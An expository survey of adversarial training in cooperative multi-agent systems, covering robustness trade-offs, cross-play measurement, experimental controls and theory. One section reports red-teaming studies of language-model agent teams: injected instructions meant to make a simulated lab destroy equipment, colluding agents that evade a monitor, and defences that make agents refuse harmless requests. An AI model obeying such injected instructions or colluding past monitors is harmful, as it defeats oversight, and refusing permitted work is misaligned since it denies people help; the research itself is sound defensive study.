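# Robustness, clean performance and coordination in adversarially trained multi-agent systems

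## Adversarial training and what a team of agents can lose by it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system harder to break. Developers attack the system while it is learning, using attacks chosen to make it fail, and it learns to withstand them. The method also works on multi-agent systems, in which two or more agents, programs that choose their own actions, share an environment. In a cooperative multi-agent system, the agents all work towards the same goal. An attacker has more ways to attack a team than a single agent, because the team's members depend on one another. Training the team under attack can make it safer, but it can also make the team worse at its ordinary task or its members worse at working together.

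Some of these teams learn entirely by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Examples are squads of units in the video game StarCraft II, swarms of simulated drones and controllers for traffic lights. Other teams consist of large language models that act by sending messages and using tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) notes that these language-model agents often communicate in free-form text, whereas older distributed systems used rigid protocols. It also warns that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone is not enough to establish how the team will behave. Reinforcement-learning teams often start adversarial training with random behaviour and develop their skills under attack, whereas language models usually have most of their skills before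 the attacks begin.

Below, an ordinary team is one that its developers trained without attacks, and a hardened team is the same team trained with them.

### Policy, return and partners

Overcooked is a video game that researchers use as a small test of cooperation. Two cooks move around a grid-shaped kitchen, fetch onions, put them in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. Every delivery pays both cooks the same reward. A cook's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. The return is the total reward collected over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

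$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policies of the whole team, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a soup delivered late worth less than one delivered early. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes.

The usual way to train such a team is self-play, in which the agents practise with the partners, or copies of themselves, that they will later be scored with. Agents trained this way can do well together but badly with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two players who must each pull one of ten levers without talking, and who earn a point only if they pull the same one. A pair trained together settles on a lever and earns 1.0 every time. If one of them is instead paired with an agent from a separate training run, which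 has settled on its own lever, the new pair usually earns nothing, while two agents choosing at random would average 0.1. Pairing agents from different training runs or methods is called cross-play. Both agents in the lever game can pull any lever, so all of their success comes from coordination, the part of a team's success that depends on its members' actions fitting together.

The pattern holds in richer games and with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), self-play agents did very well in Overcooked when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. Tests have since become broader. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) evaluates its agents in cross-play, with programs that imitate people, and with 73 human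 participants.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) traces a second weakness of self-play in cooperative games to the agents' incentives. In chess, an agent that plays itself gains by exploiting its opponent's flaws, so the flaws get repaired. In a game where two cooks share a kitchen, exposing a partner's flaw lowers both cooks' reward, so they learn to avoid situations that reveal it. The flaw remains until an unfamiliar partner or an attacker triggers it. Adversarial training restores the incentive to expose such flaws.

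### The objective and the loop

Hardening starts with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can change, by how much, and which agents it can control. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical one. The attacker sees the state of the whole environment and knows the team's algorithms. It can alter only the observations of a fixed number of agents, and each change must stay below a set size, called the attack strength.

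Once the threat model is fixed, a team has two scores. Clean performance is how well it does its task when nobody attacks it, and attacked performance is how well it does the same task under a stated attack. A team is robust to the extent that the second score stays high. Adversarial training aims at the worst case of that second score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\ J(\pi, \alpha)$$

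Here $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows at strength $\varepsilon$, and $J(\pi,\alpha)$ is the team's return when it plays policy $\pi$ under attack $\alpha$. The inner minimum gives a policy's return under the worst allowed attack, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that return is highest.

The objective has no separate term for clean performance. Suppose team A earns 10 undisturbed and 4 under the worst attack, while team B earns 7 and 5. B scores higher on this objective. If the attacker is free to do nothing, a worst-case return of 5 guarantees a clean return of at least 5, but a clean return above that doesn't improve the score. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses an average instead of a minimum, defining robustness as the expected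 return over a range of disturbances. A team can do well on that average and still fail under the attack an intelligent opponent would choose.

Nobody can search through every attack, so in practice a second learner plays the attacker. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure for single simulated robots, with an attacker that pushed on the robot's body and whose reward was the robot's reward with the sign reversed. For a team it runs as follows:

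1. Start the team and the attacker with random policies.
2. Hold the attacker fixed. Play episodes in which it attacks, and update the team so that its return rises.
3. Hold the team fixed. Play more episodes, and update the attacker so that the team's return falls.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until neither side changes much. Then discard the attacker and keep the team.

*AdverSAR* (2022) uses this alternation for a cooperative search-and-rescue team, on the hypothesis that it gives better policies than updating both sides at once. The attacker has to keep learning, because the team could memorise how to respond to a fixed one. Step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, since a team that has stopped learning is part of the attacker's environment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, use that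 fact to prove that a most harmful attacker exists for any fixed team. The loop need not find that attacker, however, and the strongest one this particular learner discovers may be noticeably less harmful.

When the attacker's strength is set to zero, the loop is ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues point out that too strong an attacker makes learning unstable and, in the extreme, can always prevent the other side from completing the task.

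### What an attacker can change

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a StarCraft II squad of five units by falsifying what one of them saw. They first trained a policy to find which actions by that unit would hurt the squad most, then looked for changes to the unit's observations that would make it choose those actions. Each observation was a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to it added up to 8.3 on average. The squad's reward fell from 20 (its clean performance) to 9.4 under attack, and its win rate fell from about 99% to zero. When the attack policy controlled the unit directly, the unit walked away from the fight and hid until its side had nearly lost. The falsified observations produced much the same behaviour.

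An attacker can also replace the action an agent has chosen, without changing its observations. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind that targets cooperation. The attack replaces the action of one randomly chosen agent, identifies which teammates would adjust most in response, and replaces their actions too over the next few steps. For example, a unit that moves to heal or shield an attacked teammate becomes the next target. A cap on the number of attacks per episode leaves the team a chance of succeeding. Existing teams trained for robustness, most of them against attacks on one agent at a time, were highly susceptible to this attack.

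Agents that communicate can be misled through their messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) tests such attacks in Traffic Junction, where cars must cross without colliding, and in Predator–Prey, where a group hunts a target. Teams that shared their raw observations suffered more than teams using RIAL, a method by which agents learn what to send. No attack significantly affected the task measure for RIAL teams in Predator–Prey or the smaller junction. The attacks still delayed these teams, which lowered their reward, so an evaluation that used only the task measure would miss the damage.

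Li, Guo and colleagues let the attacker pick one agent at the start of an episode and control everything it does until the end, without the other agents knowing which one it is. This could represent a hijacked or broken robot in a swarm. For each member that might be hostile, the objective takes the worst that member could do, and the team maximises the average over these cases. Training with a hostile teammate can also lead to self-sabotage, in which the adversary learns to wreck the shared task and its partner learns nothing from it. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), one such adversary stood still in a corner.

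A team protected against one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to another, so calling it robust means little without a stated threat model. Across 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids, Li, Mao and colleagues found that policies that withstood action noise on every agent could fail under observation noise on just one.

### Losing skill and losing fit

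An adversarially trained team that scores lower when no attacker is present may have lost individual skill or coordination. Suppose again that there are two cooks, and that during training an attacker sometimes altered one cook's observations so that the pot appeared a square away from its true position. That cook learned to approach slowly and check. It still does so when its observations are accurate, and the pair now delivers nine soups instead of twelve. A different partner would not help, because this cook has become less skilled at its task.

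Suppose instead that the attacker sometimes took over a cook's partner and made it leave the wrong things on the counter. The cook learned to ignore the counter and fetch every onion itself. It still works as quickly alone as it did before, but it no longer coordinates with a partner who sets out onions for it, and it wastes half of that partner's work.

A team's score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and cross-play distinguishes them only if it is used carefully. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, list three reasons why agents may do worse with strangers than with their own partners: they may be poorly trained, their policies may break in unfamiliar situations, or their conventions may be incompatible. Only the last is a failure of coordination in the strict sense. They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses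 one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, odd for one animal and even for the other, and Bob has to name the animal. Bob can always answer correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even. Bobs trained by self-play learned only the bulbs that their own Alice tended to light, so they failed with other Alices because of a gap in their competence, although it looked like a clash of conventions. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with all of them.

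They then ran the same check on Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play in which each episode began from a situation collected from games between mismatched pairs. No two separately trained agents practised together, so they could not develop shared conventions.

| Kitchen layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
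|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in the two hardest layouts only because the agents had seen more of the kitchen, so much of what looked like bad teamwork was unfamiliarity. A drop in cross-play after adversarial training is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that the agents have stopped relying on one another, or only that the attacks left them too little practice in ordinary situations.

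Anyone deciding whether to train a team of agents adversarially needs to know how much clean performance and coordination the team would lose, how much protection it would gain, and whether the loss is avoidable. For some problems, a trade-off is provably unavoidable. But Li, Mao and colleagues varied the training settings of ordinary teams and found that better cooperation went together with better robustness under mild disturbances, though the link weakened as the disturbances grew. A loss after adversarial training may therefore be necessary for the protection, or it may result from the particular attacks the developers chose.

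## Measuring the loss in clean performance and coordination

To find out what adversarial training costs a team, developers need ordinary and hardened teams that differ in nothing except the attacks. To separate lost skill from lost coordination, they also need to see how each agent does with partners other than its own. For a task with two agents, the procedure is:

1. Train several ordinary teams and several hardened teams, each from its own random seed (the number that fixes a run's starting weights and chance events). Give both kinds the same compute and the same amount of tuning.
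2. Play every team without attacks and record its return.
3. Train a fresh attacker against each finished team, under the same limits for all of them, and record the return under attack.
4. Pair agents from different runs, again without attacks: ordinary with ordinary, hardened with hardened, and ordinary with hardened.

Write $O$ for the ordinary teams and $H$ for the hardened ones. Steps 2 and 3 then give two numbers:

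$$\text{clean cost} = \bar{J}(O) - \bar{J}(H), \qquad \text{protection} = \bar{J}(H, \alpha_H) - \bar{J}(O, \alpha_O)$$

The bars denote averages over seeds, and $\alpha_H$ and $\alpha_O$ are the attackers trained against each kind of team. Suppose hardening lowers a kitchen's output from 12 soups to 9 when nobody attacks, and raises it from 3 to 7 under attack. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, and calculating the break-even frequency requires both the loss of 3 soups and the gain of 4.

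"The same compute" is ambiguous in step 1 because the alternating loop uses some episodes to update the attacker. If half the episodes go to the attacker and both kinds of team get the same total, a hardened team gets only half as many updates as an ordinary one and may score lower because it has practised less. Matching the number of updates instead makes the hardened run twice as long. The safest course is to train ordinary teams with both budgets. If they score as well with the smaller budget as with the larger one, lack of practice is unlikely to explain the hardened teams' lower scores.

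### Reading the cross-play scores

The two agents in a pair may have different roles, so there are two ways to mix a pair from two runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both:

$$XP(A, B) = \frac{J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)}{2}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are pairs from two training runs, and the subscript is the agent's role. Subtracting the average cross-play return from the average self-play return gives the self-play–cross-play gap. Ordinary teams usually have a gap of their own, so the effect of hardening is the amount by which the gap grows:

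$$\text{excess gap} = \left[SP(H) - XP(H,H)\right] - \left[SP(O) - XP(O,O)\right]$$

The numbers below are invented, in soups per episode, to show three outcomes that call for different remedies.

| Pairing | Lost skill | Lost compatibility | A separate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, own partner | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ordinary, partner from another ordinary run | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hardened, own partner | 9 | 12 | 12 |
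| Hardened, partner from another hardened run | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary with hardened | 8.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Excess gap | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Hardened agents that have lost skill do worse with every partner, including the ones they trained with. The gap between their scores with training partners and with strangers stays the same, and a mixed pair, with one hardened and one ordinary agent, scores between a hardened pair and an ordinary pair. Hardened agents that have lost compatibility do as well as ever with their training partners and worse only with strangers. In the last column, all the hardened teams have settled on the same new way of working, so hardened agents from different teams work well together but not with ordinary agents. Only the mixed pairs show this, and it matters to anyone who wants to replace one member of an existing team with a hardened agent.

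*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example of pure incompatibility. Two robots must avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Self-play teaches each pair to swerve to one side, chosen at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time even though each is a capable driver. Hardening could make such robots more compatible by teaching them all to slow down. They would lose time with their own partners but stop crashing into robots from other runs. Clean self-play return would fall, cross-play return would rise, and the excess gap would be negative.

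Cross-play can also make a loss of coordination look like a loss of skill. A cook that has learned to ignore its partner is equally slow with everyone, since it has no conventions that could clash. The two losses can be told apart by pairing the cook with two scripted partners, one that sets out onions and one that stands still. Suppose an ordinary cook delivers 12 soups with the first partner and 6 with the second. A cook that has lost a quarter of its skill would deliver 9 and 4.5, while one that has stopped relying on partners would deliver 6 with either.

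Real differences can be much smaller than the invented ones. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) mixes agents trained with different algorithms, with no attacks involved. On the 10v11 task, teams trained with VDN scored 19.87 and teams trained with QMIX scored 19.88, but teams that mixed the two kinds of agent scored 18.98, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.26. Detecting a loss of that size, about 4.5%, requires narrow confidence intervals.

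A narrow confidence interval requires many seeds. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, but each seed appears in seven of them, so the 28 scores are not independent, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each seed in only one pairing per implementation, which would leave four pairs from eight seeds. If the swerving robots agree on a side half the time, all four pairs will agree in one experiment out of 16, and the robots will look perfectly compatible. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in their own game also clustered around several distinct values, which they give as a reason to train enough seeds.

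A few bad runs can also distort the average. In one of their implementations, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. Hu and colleagues therefore report cross-play a second time with the worst model removed. Wolski and colleagues discard every implementation whose average self-play score is below a threshold, which removed 11 of their 22. The filter is reasonable, since two incompetent agents will do badly together whatever their conventions. But in a study of adversarial training, it could remove the teams whose skill the attacks had ruined. The loss in clean performance should therefore be measured over every seed. An experimenter who filters teams before cross-play should report how many of each kind were removed.

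Other seeds of the same program are also only a stand-in for the partners an agent will meet in use. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as a convenient proxy, because agents that cannot work with another run of their own method are unlikely to work with anything else. A high cross-play score is weaker evidence that agents will work with other partners than a low score is that they won't. Wolski and colleagues checked the proxy by varying details of the training code, such as the network's weight initialisation and number of layers. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, so the seeds were a good enough proxy there. The check covers one game and one algorithm, Other-Play, which was designed for compatibility, and the result may not carry over to hardened teams. Wolski and colleagues also cite a finding by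 Forkel and colleagues that the entropy coefficient, a setting that rewards an agent for varying its actions, can change cross-play scores considerably. Adjusting it only for the hardened teams would confound its effect with that of the attacks.

Unfamiliar situations are another confounder. After experimenting with varied starting positions, Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. In their replacement for it, broad experience alone is not enough to coordinate well. Attacks during training may narrow a team's experience of the kitchen, or widen it by forcing the cooks into odd positions. Giving ordinary and hardened teams the same varied starting positions removes part of this difference in experience.

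### A laboratory run by language-model agents

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the trade-off between robustness and coordination in a team of language-model agents. They simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents, each with its own role, planned research by messaging one another and running code. After the agents had processed two messages, an attacker sent one of them an instruction meant to make the laboratory destroy its equipment. The attacker never wrote to the agent that controlled the robot, so the instruction had to spread through the team to do damage. Robustness was the share of runs in which the laboratory did not destroy its equipment.

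The experimenters compared an undefended team with four defences. Passive instructions were a paragraph in each agent's prompt telling it to beware of suspicious messages, and active instructions also told it to work against their spread. The other two defences, called vaccines, placed a false first memory in each agent's history. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing a malicious request, and in the active one it also remembered warning its colleagues. The remembered attacks were unrelated to the one in the test. For each defence and each of five models, the experimenters ran the laboratory 36 times, three times for each of 12 versions of the attack.

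In a separate experiment, Peigné and colleagues tested whether the defences made agents less willing to follow harmless but unusual requests. They took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages. In each trial, they either added a defence or left the agent unchanged, then sent it one of six such requests. Combining six models, five conditions, 30 histories and six requests gave 5,400 trials. The language model GPT-4o judged whether the agent complied, and the acceptance rate is the share of requests that agents followed.

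| Defence | Robustness, average (%) | Acceptance, average (%) | Robustness, GPT-4o of August 2024 (%) | Acceptance, GPT-4o of August 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 | 80.6 | 91.7 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 | 100 | 26.1 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 92.2 |

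(The paper lists acceptance for only five of the six models, and the averages it gives differ slightly from the mean of those five, as they would if the sixth were included.)

Passive instructions raised robustness by about 10 points but lowered acceptance by 35 points. Active vaccines raised robustness by 13 points with no measurable loss of acceptance. With passive instructions and with the passive vaccine, the August version of GPT-4o never caused the destruction in 36 runs, yet it followed 26% of the harmless requests with the instructions and 92% with the vaccine. For that model and that attack, the loss of acceptance came from the way the defence worked and was not necessary for the protection.

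The robustness figures are less precise than the acceptance figures. If the 180 runs behind each average are independent, the gain in robustness from passive instructions has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 18 points, and the lead of active vaccines over passive instructions could easily be due to chance. Results varied by model. GPT-4o-mini had a robustness of 50% both without a defence and with the passive vaccine. With GPT-3.5, robustness and acceptance were both lower under passive instructions, though 36 runs are too few to be sure of the difference in robustness.

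These defences use prompts and memories instead of training, so the results are not evidence about adversarial training of the kind that AdvEvo-MARL applies to language-model teams. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Studies of adversarial training can still use the experimental design, which measures a defence's protection and its side effects on the same models. Robustness scores alone would not have shown a clear difference between passive instructions and active vaccines.

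Both measures have weaknesses that a better experiment could remove. A run ended when the destruction happened, when the agents stopped exchanging messages or when they reached a message limit. Every ending except the first counted as a success for robustness, so a laboratory that stopped working altogether would have scored 100%. Acceptance, which Peigné and colleagues acknowledge is a proxy for coordination, is based on how one agent answers one odd request, but most messages in a working laboratory are not odd. An agent could refuse half of such requests and still do its share of the research, or accept all of them and pass on useless results. The experimenters did not measure how much research the defended teams completed.

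Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, come closer to that. They built a framework for testing teams of language-model agents, used it with newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and matched every attacked condition with a harmless one on an identical setup. Their measure of cost is the drop in the share of harmless tasks that the team completes correctly:

$$\Delta\text{BTCR} = \text{BTCR}_{\text{undefended}} - \text{BTCR}_{\text{defended}}$$

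BTCR stands for benign task completion rate. When two conditions use the same tasks, their results are compared task by task, which removes variation due to task difficulty.

In one test, several coding agents repaired faults in a shared body of software. One defence used a separate model to summarise the output of the agents' tools before they read it, to strip out hidden instructions. The summaries lost information, and the team's task completion rate fell by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0). Another defence used a language model to inspect each action and block suspicious ones. It cut the attack success rate of a compromised agent from 72% to 12%. It also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and their completion rate did not measurably change. Counting only wrong refusals would therefore have overstated the loss in performance.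 The acceptance rates in the simulated laboratory could also overstate the loss, or understate it if a refused colleague has no other way to get what it needs.

Completion rates measure clean performance but don't isolate coordination. Researchers can test coordination with something like cross-play, applying the defence to only some agents and comparing the mixed team with a fully defended team and an undefended one. If the mixed team does worse than both, the defended agents have become harder for undefended agents to work with.

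### Robustness, recovery and tuning

Most of the evidence from reinforcement learning that clean and attacked performance can rise together comes from 82,620 experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues. They trained teams on 18 tasks: six with a pair of robot hands, six with a drone swarm, three with traffic and three with the voltage of a power grid. They varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 versions, and trained each version on every task with five seeds, for a total of 3,060 teams. Each team then went through 27 tests, one undisturbed and 26 with disturbances. The teams had met none of these disturbances in training, so the experiments describe how ordinary teams differ from one another.

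There were 13 types of disturbance. Six altered what agents observed, using random noise, an attack chosen greedily at each step, or an attack learned by reinforcement learning, each applied weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. Another six altered agents' actions in the same ways. The last changed features of the environment, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and its result was the worst of 50 samples.

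Each type of disturbance appeared in two tests, because Li, Mao and colleagues separate robustness from resilience. Robustness is the return while the disturbance goes on. Resilience is the return after it stops, starting from the situation it left behind:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \text{start in } s_u\right]$$

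Here $u$ is a disturbance, $s_u$ is the state it leaves the team in, and $t_u$ is the time it ends. Two cases with drones show that a team can have either property without the other. One pair of drones recovered well after a disturbance but drifted off its targets while false observations continued. Another pair reached its goal among extra obstacles, with minor collisions, but when it started close to the goal after the disturbance, it accelerated too hard, overshot and could not settle. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels for these two cases, but the behaviour it describes fits the paper's definitions as presented here.) An attack may be brief, so a hardened team also needs a test of how well it recovers afterwards.

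The link between undisturbed performance and robustness weakened almost linearly as disturbances cut the teams' performance more, with a correlation of 0.85. For resilience, the correlation was 0.76. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that optimising ordinary cooperation is enough for small disturbances, but that large ones need dedicated methods.

Differences in competence could explain part of the correlation between clean and attacked performance. A team that has learned little does badly with or without noise, so the two scores will rise together across a collection that includes many such teams. There might still be a trade-off among the best teams, where improving one score further lowers the other. Testing for this would require comparing well-tuned ordinary teams with well-tuned adversarially trained ones.

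Robustness carried over poorly between types of disturbance. Scores under different observation disturbances correlated more closely with each other than with scores under action disturbances. Robustness also carried over poorly between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. MADDPG, which keeps adding noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations.

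In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting made more difference than changing the algorithm. In the most sensitive tasks, one change could shift undisturbed performance by 190% and robustness by 1,123%. The best settings also varied by task. In additional tests on common benchmarks, giving each agent its own network instead of a shared one raised the score of a simulated running robot from about 19,300 to 28,300 but lowered that of a small StarCraft squad from 18.6 to 11.6.

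Combining good settings for each task improved clean performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings using the same three scores they report, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They then applied the settings to ERNIE, a method for training robust teams, and improved its clean performance by 89%, robustness by 66% and resilience by 83%. They report ERNIE's results only as gains over its own default settings and don't compare its returns with an ordinary team's, so the experiments don't show whether ERNIE reduces clean performance.

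Poor tuning can easily look like a trade-off between robustness and clean performance. If a hardened team earns 10 at default settings, a gain of 89% from tuning would bring it to about 19. Compared with a well-tuned ordinary team that earns 20, the untuned hardened team seems to have lost half its clean return to hardening, while the tuned one has lost about a twentieth. This mistake is easy to make because researchers usually inherit settings that somebody else tuned for clean performance and then add attacks. Tuning only the hardened team would cause the opposite error and hide a real loss. Researchers should tune both kinds of team with a search of the same size over the same settings, and use the same rule to choose the best result.

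Which saved version of a team is tested can mislead in the same way. Li, Mao and colleagues found that robustness kept changing after clean performance had levelled off. They saved the version with the highest sum of clean performance, robustness and resilience, and compared it with the last version from the run. The selected version was 14% more robust on average, and its clean performance was 3% higher. If an experimenter selects hardened teams this way but uses the last version of the ordinary teams, part of the apparent protection will come from the selection.

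### Controls

Developers often adversarially train a copy of a team that already works. This copy gets extra training as well as exposure to attacks, and the extra training alone may help or harm it, so comparing it only with the original team would mix up the two effects. The control is a second copy of the original team, trained on the ordinary task for the same number of additional updates.

A further set of teams should train with random disturbances of the same size and frequency as the attacks. Lee and colleagues, for example, limit their attacker to $K_{WP}$ attacks per episode, each consisting of one initial step and $t_{WP}$ follow-up steps, so it can alter actions in at most $K_{WP}(t_{WP}+1)$ steps. A matching control would alter the actions of as many agents in as many steps, but choose the agents, steps and replacement actions at random. If these teams are as robust as the hardened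 ones, the intelligent attacker was unnecessary. If they lose as much clean performance but gain less protection, the loss probably comes from training under disruption of any kind. If they lose little clean performance while the hardened teams lose a lot, the attacker's choices caused the loss, and a different attacker might avoid it.

The attacker in step 3 must be new because a team may have learned the habits of the one it trained with. The experimenter freezes the team, trains several attackers against it from different seeds and selects the most damaging one. The team is then scored against that attacker in fresh episodes, because the attacker that did best in the selection episodes was probably also lucky in them. The ordinary teams need their own attackers, trained with the same budget. An attacker trained on a hardened team may miss an ordinary team's worst weaknesses, which would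 make the ordinary team look more robust than it is and the protection from hardening look too small.

The language-model experiments lacked this control. Peigné and colleagues used 12 fixed attack messages, and Hagag and colleagues say that their fixed attacks probably make the defences look stronger than they are. Fixed attacks can still show how narrow a defence is if the experimenter changes the threat model. The monitor that cut a compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12% had no effect on the success rate of two colluding agents, which was 30% with or without it.

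## Whether robustness must cost clean performance

A controlled comparison can show that hardening lowered a team's clean performance, but not whether a better method would have avoided the loss. For simple problems, theory can show whether the loss was avoidable. The debate over whether robustness must reduce clean performance began with image classifiers, which make one decision at a time, and later moved to agents that make many. Nearly all of it concerns a single learner, so applying its conclusions to teams takes some inference.

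### A task where the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classifier must guess a label, +1 or −1, from one reliable number and many weak ones. The reliable number equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak number is mostly noise. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η if the label is +1 or −η if the label is −1, where η is small.

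If η = 0.03, each weak number has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

Now let an attacker change every number by up to 2η, which is 0.06. That is far too little to reverse the reliable number, but it moves the centre of every weak number from η to −η, or the other way round. The average now has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against this attack, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ obeys

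$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reliable number is right. With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% means $\delta = 0.01$, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the cap is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%.

The 19% can be derived by treating the average of the weak numbers as always right before the attack. The reliable number then agrees with the average in 95% of cases and is wrong in the other 5%. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must follow the average in four-fifths of the disagreements, because 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The attack reverses the average, so both signals are now wrong in 5% of cases, and in the other 95% they disagree and the reliable number is right. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the natural ones, so it still follows the average in four-fifths of them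 and is right in only 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 of all cases.

More training data would not help, since the cap applies even to a classifier that knows the probabilities exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives a simple linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. They also prove that, for the same η, adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak numbers, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

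Their experiments with real images fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% as the attacks used in training grew to 2, 4 and 8 of the 255 steps of pixel brightness. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, training against the weakest attacks didn't lower clean accuracy, and with few training examples adversarial training improved it. The decline on CIFAR-10 doesn't prove that photographs have the structure of the example, because a weakness in the training method could also cause it.

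### Classes that lie far apart

The theorem requires an attack big enough to make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the usual attacks on images are that big. They call data r-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart, where the distance between two images is the difference at the pixel that differs most.

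| Images | Usual attack strength | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(For the last two collections, the figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.)

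Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the attack strength, r, so a perfect classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible example. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the result is within r of a cat but more than r from any dog, because every dog was more than 2r from the original. The classifier therefore still labels it a cat.

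The data in the example of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because normal noise has no upper limit, so either label can produce any set of weak numbers, and the attack covers the whole distance between the two centres. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under its own definition, this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. With 10,000 weak numbers, the odds are more than three million to one that an undisturbed input whose weak numbers average −0.03 has the label −1, even if the reliable number is +1. The attacker has therefore changed the evidence that a perfect classifier would use. The loss of clean performance is unavoidable if real attackers can do that; otherwise, the example assumes too powerful an attacker.

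When classes are separated, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but it may still be hard to learn. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible image of a cat or dog, whereas a real one is trained on a limited set of images, and the training image nearest to a new cat may well be a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, although they measured only samples.

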